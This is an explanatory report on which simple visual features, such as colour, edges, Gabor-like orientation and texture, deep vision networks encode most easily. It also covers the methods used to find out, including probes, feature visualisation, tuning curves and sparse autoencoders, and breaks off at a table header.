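# Which simple visual features are easiest for deep vision networks to encode

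## What does it mean for a network to encode a visual feature, and for a feature to be easy?

A deep vision network is a computer program that turns an image into a prediction, usually the name of the main object in it, by passing the pixel values through a series of simple arithmetic steps called layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in those steps, adjusting them gradually until the predictions match the labels on a large collection of example images. Networks trained this way repeatedly learn the same small set of image properties: contrasts between colours, edges at particular angles, stripes of particular widths, short lines and curves, and patches of texture.

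Researchers have measured in several ways how easily networks encode visual features, and the rankings differ, so any claim that one feature is easiest has to specify the measure. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, could read colour from the activity of networks with random, untrained weights more accurately than shape, and shape more accurately than texture. *Shape or Texture* (2021) followed a network as it trained on photographs and found that its later layers were very sensitive to texture at the start and became more sensitive to shape afterwards. Both results can be true, because the first concerns untrained networks and the second concerns changes during training, and the studies also used different images.

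### From pixels to units

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, commonly between 0 and 255. A picture 224 pixels on a side is thus an array of 224 × 224 × 3 values, about 150,000 in all. A convolutional network processes this array with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. Then it shifts the filter by a pixel or more (the stride) and repeats the sum:

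$$y_{i,j} = b + \sum_{c}\sum_{u}\sum_{v} w_{u,v,c}\; x_{i+u,\,j+v,\,c}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $w$ the weights and $b$ the bias. The indices $u$ and $v$ run over the rows and columns of the filter, and $c$ over the three colours. Strictly speaking, this is cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the filter first. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* explains that the flip makes no difference to the outputs when training sets the weights.

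For a worked case, take a 3 by 3 filter for vertical edges, which Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, lists as the Prewitt operator, and ignore colour and bias for the moment:

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose the left and middle columns of the patch are dark (20) and the right column is bright (200). Each row contributes −20 + 0 + 200 = 180, so the three rows total 540. If the whole patch has brightness 200, each row contributes −200 + 0 + 200 = 0, so the total is 0, as it is for any uniform brightness.

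| Patch under the filter | Sum |
|---|---|
| Vertical boundary, dark (20) to bright (200) | 540 |
| Uniform, any brightness | 0 |
| Horizontal boundary, 20 to 200 | 0 |
| Diagonal boundary in steps, 20 to 200 | 360 |
| Vertical boundary, bright (200) to dark (20) | −540 |
| Fainter vertical boundary, 20 to 140 | 360 |

Most convolutional networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. After that step, the filter responds only to dark-to-bright boundaries, so the network needs a second, mirrored filter to detect bright-to-dark ones.

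A simple edge filter is easy to learn when the training data includes the correct output for every position. Dive into Deep Learning starts a two-weight filter at random values and trains it to match the outputs of the edge filter (1, −1). After ten rounds of adjustment, the weights are about (1.04, −0.93). An image classifier is given only object labels, so we still need to explain why it also learns edge filters.

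A layer applies many filters side by side, and each produces its own map of responses, called a channel. A unit is one channel, meaning one filter applied at every position; some papers call it a neuron. The first layer's filters have separate weights for red, green and blue, so a unit can subtract green from red as easily as it subtracts left from right. Filters in the next layer take all of the previous layer's channels as input. Many networks also pool between layers, keeping only the largest or average response in each small block of positions, which shrinks the map and makes it less sensitive to small shifts.

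Stacking layers widens the receptive field, the patch of the image that can affect a unit's response at one position. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the filter width and $s_l$ the stride of layer $l$. A 7 by 7 filter with stride 2, then 3 by 3 pooling with stride 2, then a 3 by 3 filter, give widths of 7, 11 and 19 pixels. A unit at that third step cannot respond to the outline of a dog 150 pixels tall, only to a piece of it. The practical limit is tighter still: Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve, so that the part that matters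 covers only a fraction of the theoretical field.

Vision networks are usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand in more than 20,000 categories. Most experiments use the subset from its annual competition, about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Researchers often study three convolutional networks from that competition: AlexNet (2012), InceptionV1 (2014) and the much deeper ResNet family (2015). The main alternative to convolutional networks is the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Every layer then mixes information between all the tokens through an operation called attention. One extra token, the class token, accumulates the information for the final prediction.

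### The features themselves

A feature, in what follows, is a property of the image and not a part of the network. The features that matter most are these:

- Colour is the balance of red, green and blue at a place. Colour contrast is a difference in that balance between neighbouring places, or between one colour and its rough complement.
- Orientation is the angle of an edge or line.
- Spatial frequency is how finely brightness or colour alternates. A striped pattern with eight light-dark pairs across a 224-pixel image has eight cycles per image, each 28 pixels wide. Vision scientists count cycles per degree of visual angle instead, a degree being about the width of a little finger at arm's length.
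- Curvature is how quickly the orientation changes as one moves along a line. A straight line has none, and a small circle has more than a large one.
- Texture is a repeated local pattern, such as fur or brickwork, whose identity survives when its pieces move around.
- Local shape is the contour of a small part, such as an ear or a corner; global shape is the arrangement of the whole outline.

The distinction between texture and shape varies between experiments. In one image set that Hermann and Lampinen used, a large letter is made of many small copies of another letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture, even though the small letters have shapes too.

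Orientation and spatial frequency come together in the Gabor filter, a patch of stripes that fades out from its centre:

$$g(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2 + \gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda} + \psi\right)$$

$$x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$$

The cosine produces the stripes and the exponential makes them fade. The wavelength $\lambda$ is the width of one light-dark cycle, so $1/\lambda$ is the spatial frequency. The angle $\theta$ sets the direction across the stripes. The phase $\psi$ shifts the stripes relative to the center of the patch, which falls on a bright stripe when $\psi = 0$ and on a dark-to-bright edge when $\psi = -90°$. The spread $\sigma$ sets how far the pattern extends, and a filter with more cycles inside that spread responds to a narrower range of stripe widths. A ratio $\gamma$ below 1 stretches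 the patch along the stripes. The Prewitt filter above is a small Gabor filter with $\theta = 0$, $\lambda = 4$ pixels, $\psi = -90°$ and a very large $\sigma$, for which the formula gives −1, 0, 1 in every row.

Engineers used banks of Gabor filters to classify textures long before deep learning (Yuille and Kersten, 2026, *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*). The early filters of the mammalian visual system also resemble Gabor filters.

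### The first steps of human vision

The human retina has three types of cone cell, most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths of light (L, M and S). *Coding of color and form in the geniculostriate visual pathway* (Lennie and Movshon, 2005), a review of the pathway from eye to cortex based mainly on work in monkeys, describes three groups of later cells that combine the cones' signals. Two are colour-opponent. One sets L against M, roughly red against green, and the other sets S against the rest, roughly blue against yellow. The third group adds cone signals and so follows brightness. Cells in all three groups respond almost equally to a pattern at any angle.

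That changes in V1, the primary visual cortex, where most cells respond to a limited range of orientations and spatial frequencies. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered this around 1960, distinguished simple cells from complex cells. A simple cell's receptive field has adjoining strips, and light excites the cell in some strips and inhibits it in others, so a bar must be at the right angle and in the right place to excite it. A common model of a simple cell is a Gabor filter followed by a ReLU. A complex cell responds to a bar at its preferred angle anywhere in its receptive field, much as a unit that pools over several simple cells would. Most cells of both kinds respond best to patterns without colour. The cells most sensitive to colour, perhaps 10% of those Lennie and Movshon count, are mostly not selective for orientation and favour coarse patterns.

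### Three meanings of "encode"

The claim that a layer encodes orientation can be read in different ways. The weakest reading is that the layer carries information about orientation, so a linear probe (a simple classifier) can use all the layer's activations to predict the angle better than chance. A more specific reading is that one unit is tuned to orientation, responding most to one angle and less to others.

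The table of sums above shows why these differ. The Prewitt filter is tuned to vertical edges, but a strong diagonal boundary and a faint vertical one can both produce its response of 360, so that unit alone can't reveal the angle. A second unit tuned to horizontal edges removes the ambiguity, because the diagonal boundary excites both units and the vertical one excites only the first. Conversely, a layer can carry information about a feature that no single unit is tuned to.

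The third reading is that the network uses the feature to make its decision. Neither of the other two readings guarantees this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. The same problem arises in brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

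Networks supply measured cases. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tested an AlexNet that leaned towards texture when it classified images. Probes on its convolutional layers nonetheless recovered shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with only 65.6%. (In the last layers of a ResNet-50, with the same leaning, texture was the easier of the two to recover.)

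Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested more directly whether a network uses the information a probe can decode. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, then copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, yet copying that token did not change the count. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same kind of token, but copying it changed the answer. The experiment shows that a probe's accuracy can overstate or understate how much a network uses the information, though it involved only one small model and artificial images, and a count is hardly a simple visual feature.

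### Five measures of ease

The first measure is how accurately a linear probe can decode a feature from an untrained network. Random filters preserve much of the information in an image, and the probe's accuracy shows which features survive. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, where chance accuracy was one in seven. By this measure, a feature can be easy before the network has learned anything. The result also depends on the images, since ten distinct colours on plain shapes are easier to decode than the colours of a forest. Something similar may hold in biology. Lennie and Movshon report a model in which haphazard wiring from the retina reproduced the orientation selectivity in V1 surprisingly well.

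Another measure of ease is the depth at which a feature appears. If units tuned to a feature appear in the first layer or two, the network needs few steps to compute it. This measure favours local features, because a receptive field of 7 or 11 pixels can contain an edge or a colour contrast but not a global outline. It also doesn't show whether the network would learn a shallow feature sooner than a deeper one, or rely on it more.

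Researchers can also measure ease by saving copies of a network during training and noting when each feature appears. This measure mixes ease with usefulness, because a feature may appear early if it predicts the correct label well. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) scores how available a cue (any feature that predicts the label) is to a network. Cues that the network learned faster got higher scores, and the same cue's score rose when it agreed with the correct label more often.

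The fourth measure is recurrence, which is whether a feature appears again in a network trained from different random weights or with a different architecture. In *Thread: Circuits*, a project to study InceptionV1 unit by unit, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found curve detectors in every vision model they examined in detail. Recurrence can also be measured numerically, by correlating the similarities that two networks assign to pairs of images. Hermann and Lampinen found a correlation of 0.62 between networks trained to classify shape and 0.41 between networks trained to classify texture. Two untrained networks also scored 0.62, so high agreement can come from the architecture and the images without any learning.

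The last measure puts features in competition. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a cue's predictivity, the probability that the cue alone gives the correct label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the image. If two cues are equally predictive and the trained network still relies more on one, predictivity cannot explain the preference, and availability is the natural candidate. The result applies only to the cues compared, so if colour beats shape, we still don't know how colour would fare against brightness. Researchers also use two criteria for which cue wins. Hermann and Lampinen tested which cue a probe could read better from the trained network, while Hermann and colleagues tested which cue the network's classifications followed. A feature can win by the first criterion and lose by the second, as shape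 did in AlexNet.

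## How do researchers find out what a unit or a layer encodes?

Every measure of how easily a network encodes a feature depends on some method for finding out what the network encodes, and each method can mislead in a different way. To study a single unit, researchers can display its weights, look for images that activate it, or record its responses to stripes at many angles. Other methods, such as linear probes, describe a whole layer at once.

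### Displaying the weights

Researchers can display a first-layer filter as a small picture, because each weight multiplies one colour value of one pixel. InceptionV1's first filters are 7 pixels square and cover three colour channels, so each has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. If zero is shown as mid-grey, positive weights as lighter values and negative weights as darker ones, an edge filter appears as a light band next to a dark one. The picture shows every weight in the sum that the unit computes, and leaves out only the bias.

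Reading a unit's weights directly stops working at the second layer, where the weights multiply the outputs of other units instead of pixels. Each second-layer unit in InceptionV1 has 64 weights, one for each first-layer channel, and they mean little until we know what those channels respond to.

### Finding images that excite a unit

For deeper units, the simplest method is to run many photographs through the network, record the unit's response to each, and look at the photographs that produced the highest responses. For units in early layers, it helps to crop each photograph to the receptive field where the response peaked.

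These photographs show what accompanies a strong response, which may not be what causes it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, point out that dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, so a row of dog photographs can't show which of the two excites the unit. The top photographs also leave out everything that excites the unit only moderately. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, therefore divided the range from zero to the strongest response into ten equal intervals and sampled images from each.

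### Making an image that excites a unit

Feature visualisation creates the image instead of searching for it. If $a(x)$ is the unit's response to image $x$, the aim is to find the image that makes $a(x)$ as large as possible. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the usual procedure, which is to freeze the network's weights and repeatedly adjust the pixels:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

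The derivative, or gradient, measures how much a slight increase in each pixel would raise the response. The step size $\eta$ sets how much the pixels change at each step. Training uses the same calculus but changes the weights and keeps the image fixed.

For a first-layer unit at one position, the gradient is the filter itself, so starting from a plain grey image that excites the unit slightly, the procedure draws the filter. In deeper layers the gradient changes as the image changes, and the result is harder to predict and usually ugly. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) started from random noise and, without further constraints, got images full of fine, meaningless patterns that still excited the unit strongly. They don't fully understand why, but strides and pooling seem to be part of the cause, because they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

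Researchers address this with regularisation, which means adding constraints that push the image towards something more natural. Some penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps per image, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. A stronger option is to train a second model on real photographs and allow only images to which it assigns a high probability. This gives the most realistic results, but makes it unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the second model.

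Olah and colleagues note that regularising a visualisation with a penalty on fine patterns also discourages real edges. A unit that prefers very fine stripes could therefore appear to prefer coarser ones, so a visualisation is weak evidence about spatial frequency. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues more generally that hand-designed constraints may introduce outside biases, and proposes deriving the constraint from the distribution of images instead.

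### Why one image is not enough

A single visualisation of one InceptionV1 unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, with a diversity term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. They all had a fur texture, and the photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

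Finding the image that maximises a unit's response can miss part of what the unit encodes, even when the feature is as simple as an edge. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) simulated a complex cell, a type of cell found in V1. Its response to stripes of its preferred angle and width stayed above 80% of the maximum at every phase, but one phase produced a slightly stronger response than the rest. Maximising the response therefore usually returned a Gabor patch at that phase, as it would for a simple cell, and didn't reveal that the cell responds strongly at every phase, which is what makes it complex.

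Their solution was to optimise a batch of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together, maximising

$$\sum_{i} a(x_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(x_i) \;+\; \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term rewards strong responses. In the second, $P$ is the probability of the image under a model of natural images. The third rewards the distance $d$ between the two most similar images in the batch. Using the average distance would work less well, because the images could then cluster at two opposite phases and miss the others.

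Cadena and colleagues applied this to VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers of weights. For the 256 units of one fairly early layer, they could make the images between 2 and 100 times as different from each other while keeping at least 90% of the response. Units in the same network with random weights tolerated much less variation, so the tolerance must have come from training. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background of any colour, whatever the position or orientation of the lines. A single image would have made the unit seem to respond only to that exact grid.

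### How reliable are feature visualisations?

If a visualisation explains a unit, it should help people predict what the unit responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on units from InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images that excited a unit strongly and others that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time with visualisations as references and 92% with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. When the only reference was one strongly exciting image, accuracy fell to 65% with visualisations and 73% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants.

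The comparison somewhat favours photographs, because the references and the correct answer both come from the unit's top images. If those images all show dogs, a participant can match them without knowing what about the dogs activates the unit. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues made this shortcut less useful by showing people two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asking which copy activated the unit more. Accuracy was about 67% with visualisations, between 66% and 67% with other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. Photographs lost their advantage and the two performed about equally, even though visualisations are supposed to be good at isolating what makes a unit respond.

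In a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found the same weakness in other networks. They collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, and photographs helped more than visualisations in every network. For two of the networks, they made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme test images with images from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Accuracy with visualisations then fell close to chance. The study left out the very first convolutional layers, because researchers can read those filters directly, so its results apply less to the simplest features than to later ones.

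Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations display anything. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from visualisations in progress. Visualisations start from noise, so they are easy to tell from photographs, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. An altered unit responded normally to photographs, for example of feathers, but during visualisation it gave the response of another unit, such as one for donuts. Altering the whole final layer in this way reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.146% to 68.744%. With a second method, they made all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

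Few researchers study sabotaged networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unmodified InceptionV1. They made a visualisation for each class and compared the activity it produced in every layer with the activity produced by photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two differed about as much as the activity produced by photographs of different classes. This casts doubt on visualisations of whole objects, but it is weaker evidence against visualisations of edge units, because they tested only final-layer units and accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in its low-level features.

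Geirhos and colleagues also made a more general mathematical argument. A perfect visualisation shows which images produce a unit's highest or lowest response, but very little about its response to other images. They proved that for any neural network unit, there is another with the same extreme images and values whose other responses differ so much that no method can predict both units well from those extremes alone. This limit applies even to a weighted sum of several pixels. The image that maximises the sum has every pixel at full brightness or black, which reveals the sign of each weight but not its size.

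Researchers who use visualisations to catalogue units reasonably reply that the picture is a convenient label, like a variable name in a computer program, and that other evidence has to confirm it. Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualisation alone would never give a satisfactory understanding. Following this advice, researchers studying *curve detectors* in InceptionV1 checked the visualisations against photographs at every response level, labels assigned by hand, and drawn curves. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree, since they recommend visualisations for exploring a network but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis.

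*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualization to a model that predicts human brain activity. The fusiform face area, a brain region, was already known to respond strongly to faces, and the method produced face-like images for it. But the clearest face was not the image with the highest predicted response, so the study recommends running the method several times and comparing the results by eye.

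### Tuning curves and the orientation selectivity index

Researchers can check a label more directly by drawing images that differ in one property and plotting the unit's response against that property. Neuroscientists call this plot a tuning curve. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, for instance, uses tuning curves to study units that respond to a fine pattern beside a coarse one. To test orientation, researchers usually use gratings, which are sets of parallel stripes.

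In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) used this method on vision transformers. They showed the models 720 images of gratings, covering 36 angles spaced 5 degrees apart, four phases and five spatial frequencies. They combined the responses at the four phases by taking the root mean square, so that the position of the stripes would not affect the result. For each unit, they kept the spatial frequency at which the unit was most selective.

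The orientation selectivity index (OSI) reduces the resulting curve to a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k r_k\, e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the unit's response at angle $\theta_k$ minus its lowest response at any angle. The formula represents each response as an arrow of length $r_k$ pointing in the direction $2\theta_k$, adds the arrows end to end, and divides the length of the result by the arrows' total length. It doubles the angle because a line looks the same after a 180-degree turn.

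Suppose a unit's responses are 8, 3, 0 and 3 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Doubling the angles makes the arrows point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The two arrows of length 3 point in opposite directions and cancel, so the sum of the arrows has length 8. The individual lengths add up to 8 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 14, so the index is 8/14, or about 0.57.

| Responses at 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° | OSI |
|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
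| 8, 3, 0, 3 | 0.57 |
| 18, 13, 10, 13 | 0.57 |
| 8, 0, 8, 0 | 0 |

A unit that responds equally to vertical and horizontal lines, and never to diagonals, scores 0 although its tuning is obvious. Subtracting the lowest response also hides how strongly a unit responds to every angle. The unit with responses of 18, 13, 10 and 13 responds fairly strongly to all four, and without the subtraction it would score only 8/54, or about 0.15. Mohan and colleagues subtract because responses in a transformer can be negative, and the formula doesn't work with negative lengths. Because the subtraction changes the score, index values from studies with different conventions are hard to compare.

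Random variation also pushes the index above zero. To measure this effect, Mohan and colleagues shuffled the angle labels many times and recalculated the index each time, again keeping the best of the five spatial frequencies. They counted a unit as selective if fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores were at least as high as its real score. About 5% of units would pass this test even in a layer with no orientation tuning. They also measured the sharpness of tuning as the number of degrees from the preferred angle at which the response drops to half its height.

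### Features spread over several units

A single unit is not always the right thing to study, although everything so far assumes it is. Olah and colleagues found a unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by encoding each feature as its own combination of units.

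A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover those combinations. It approximates the layer's activations $h$ at one position as a sum of fixed patterns:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a pattern across the layer's units, and $f_i$ is its strength. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the patterns' total strength, so that only a few are active at a time. Papers on the method call these patterns features, but this report calls them latents and keeps "feature" for properties of the image.

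Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many latents as inputs. Earlier attempts to classify one second-layer unit had failed. The autoencoder split that unit's activity into latents for brightness gradients at several angles, for colour contrast and for edges. Other latents responded to curves at angles that no single unit covered. Counting tuned units can therefore underestimate what a layer encodes, even when the features are simple.

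The results depend partly on the researcher's settings. Gorton examined a unit that responded to curves in two very different directions, and the autoencoder split it into one latent for each direction and a third that still responded to both. Raising the penalty weakened the mixed latent and strengthened the other two. Gorton's paper gives examples but no systematic count. Even so, Mohan and colleagues chose latents as their main units for measuring orientation in vision transformers, because a transformer's main activations don't divide naturally into units.

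### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe a procedure for probing a layer that works for any labelled feature:

1. Freeze the network, run labelled images through it, and save the activations of one layer.
2. Reduce the number of activations if necessary. The early layers of Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, produce a few million per image. One can average each channel over all positions, at the price of losing where things are, or keep a fixed random subset.
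3. Train a linear classifier on some of the images. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up a score for each possible answer, and chooses the answer with the highest score.
4. Measure its accuracy on images that it did not see in training.

The last step guards against memorisation. When there are more activations than images, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Unlike a deep network, the probe can't get stuck in a poor solution during training.

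A high score means that the information is easy to extract, not that there is a lot of it. A layer cannot contain more information about an image than the pixels do, but Alain and Bengio found that the error of probes for object category fell almost steadily with depth in a ResNet-50, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. The network had rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

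Comparing a probe's score with that of a probe on an untrained network is a stricter test than comparing it with chance. On images of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio's probes had an error rate of 8% on the pixels and only 2% after layers with random weights. For a simple feature, a probe on an untrained network can be nearly perfect, as it was for colour in Hermann and Lampinen's AlexNet. In that case, we can't infer what the network learned from a high score after training.

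The probe itself may also do too much of the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on a language model. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech. In the control task, they gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control:

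| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but became far better at memorising, which is the main reason to prefer linear probes. The same control would work for images if each object had a random label and appeared in many positions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, low selectivity means that we can't tell whether the probe relied on the feature or on something irrelevant. It does not prove that the feature is absent.

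### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems without matching their units. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need a labelled feature. The researcher shows both systems the same images and, for each system, calculates how different its activity is for every pair of images. The similarity score is the correlation between the two lists of differences. Hermann and Lampinen used this method to calculate their figures for agreement between networks.

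Researchers can also calculate one of the lists of differences from a feature, such as orientation. For gratings at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, Mohan and colleagues' formula gives a difference of 1 for perpendicular pairs and 0.5 for all other pairs. If the differences in a layer's activity follow the same pattern, the activity preserves the relative spacing of the angles.

The method's weakness is that it gives most weight to whatever causes the most variation in activity. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two properties of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries had an odd sum. The networks learned both perfectly. In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues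 (2025) report that the easy property explained over 50% of the variation in the layer just before the output, and the hard one only about 5%.

A network that computed both an easy and a hard property looked very similar to one that computed only the easy property, and very different from one that computed only the hard one. This is partly because networks learn easy features first, but training on the hard property first only narrowed the gap. The rest of the gap seems to arise because networks can compute a hard property in several incompatible ways, so different networks represent it differently. The tasks were artificial, but the problem affects any attempt to measure how reliably a feature recurs across networks. Two vision networks may score as similar because they both encode colour and edges, even if they differ in everything more complicated.

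### From decodable to used

None of these methods shows that a network uses a feature to reach its decision. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a stricter standard from neuroscience: activity represents a feature only if researchers can reliably decode the feature from it and if changing the activity changes behaviour in the expected way. Huang and Chang's copying experiment tested for the second condition.

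Researchers can also suppress one feature in ordinary photographs and compare the network's accuracy before and after. Converting the photographs to grey removes colour, blurring them removes fine detail, and cutting them into tiles and shuffling the tiles destroys the global shape while leaving most of the texture. If accuracy falls, the network probably relied on the missing feature. This test requires no access to the network's activations, and people can take it too.

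The size of the fall in accuracy can be hard to interpret, though. Blurring weakens both edges and texture, so a fall after blurring doesn't show which of them the network used. A network that wasn't trained on shuffled tiles may also fail because of the new boundaries between them, even if it never used global shape. And a small fall doesn't prove that the feature was unimportant, since a network that normally relies on a banana's colour may still recognise a grey one by its outline.

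## Which simple features appear in the first layers of a trained network?

The first layer of a convolutional network trained on photographs usually contains two main kinds of filter, Gabor filters and colour-contrast units. Colour-contrast units respond to one colour against a roughly complementary one, such as blue beside yellow. AlexNet learned both kinds in 2012, and most convolutional networks since then have too. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) treats Gabor-like filters in the first layer as an established result across a wide range of settings. Researchers can see these filters directly in the weights, so the finding doesn't depend on feature visualisation or the choice of test images.

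### Why Gabor filters come in pairs

A first-layer Gabor filter almost always has a partner with the same weights but opposite signs. As with the vertical-edge filter in the first section, the ReLU limits each of them to either dark-to-bright or bright-to-dark edges, so the network needs both. If $a$ is the filter's sum before the ReLU, the next layer can recover both its sign and its size from the pair:

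$$a = \text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(-a), \qquad |a| = \text{ReLU}(a) + \text{ReLU}(-a)$$

Subtracting the two responses shows which side of the edge is bright. Adding them gives the strength of the edge, whichever side is bright.

InceptionV1 has both Gabor filters and colour-contrast units, but they are messier than in most networks, and many only roughly fit either type. Researchers on the Circuits project suspect that training didn't adjust the first layer very well. The gradient for a first-layer weight passes back through every later layer and can shrink on the way. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, just before deep networks became much easier to train thanks to batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, and the Adam optimiser, which sets a separate step size for each weight. The researchers say they can't confirm this explanation.

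### The first five layers of InceptionV1

The Circuits researchers used visualisations, photographs and the weights between layers to sort all 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families of similar units. The receptive-field widths below come from the formula in the first section, applied to the widest path through each layer.

| Layer | Units | Receptive field (pixels) | Main families that appear |
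|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 7 | Gabor filters and colour contrast (together most of the layer) |
| 2 | 64 | 11 | Complex Gabors, coarser edges, colour contrast that tolerates small shifts |
| 3 | 192 | 19 | Lines (about 25% of units), tiny curves, corners, colour centre-surround, textures |
| 4 | 256 | up to 59 | Curves, small circles, triangles, black-and-white detectors, high-low frequency detectors (15 units, about 6%) |
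| 5 | 480 | up to 91 | Object boundaries, larger curves (10 units, about 2%), spirals, fur, crude heads |

A line detector responds best to one longer line, rather than to a small patch of stripes as a Gabor filter does. A colour centre-surround unit responds to one colour in the middle of its receptive field and a different colour around it. The third layer also has several kinds of texture unit, including units for cross-hatching and for generally fine or coarse patterns.

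In the fourth layer, small-circle detectors combine early curves with the single tiny circle detector of the third layer. Triangle detectors combine lines at different angles, although later layers mostly seem to use them as general detectors of several edges at once. The black-and-white detectors have a simpler construction. Nearly all their large weights are negative and come from colour units, so the response is roughly

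$$r = \text{ReLU}\Big(b - \sum_i w_i c_i\Big)$$

where each $c_i$ is the response of a colour unit, each $w_i$ is positive, and $b$ is a positive constant. Any strong colour pushes the sum below zero, so only a colourless area excites the unit. Earlier colour units mostly compare a colour with its complement, while units from the fourth layer onwards often compare a colour with the absence of colour.

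This catalogue suggests that colour is available from the start and that most textures take a few more layers. Baloian, Murrugarra-Llerena and Saavedra (2021), in *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet*, measured this in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They collected 100 pictures of clothing for each of ten colours and 100 for each of ten patterns, such as stripes, leopard print and sequins. At each of five depths in the network, they averaged each unit's response over the whole image. They then gave each picture the most common label among the five pictures with the most similar averages. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

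| Depth | Values per image | Colour | Texture |
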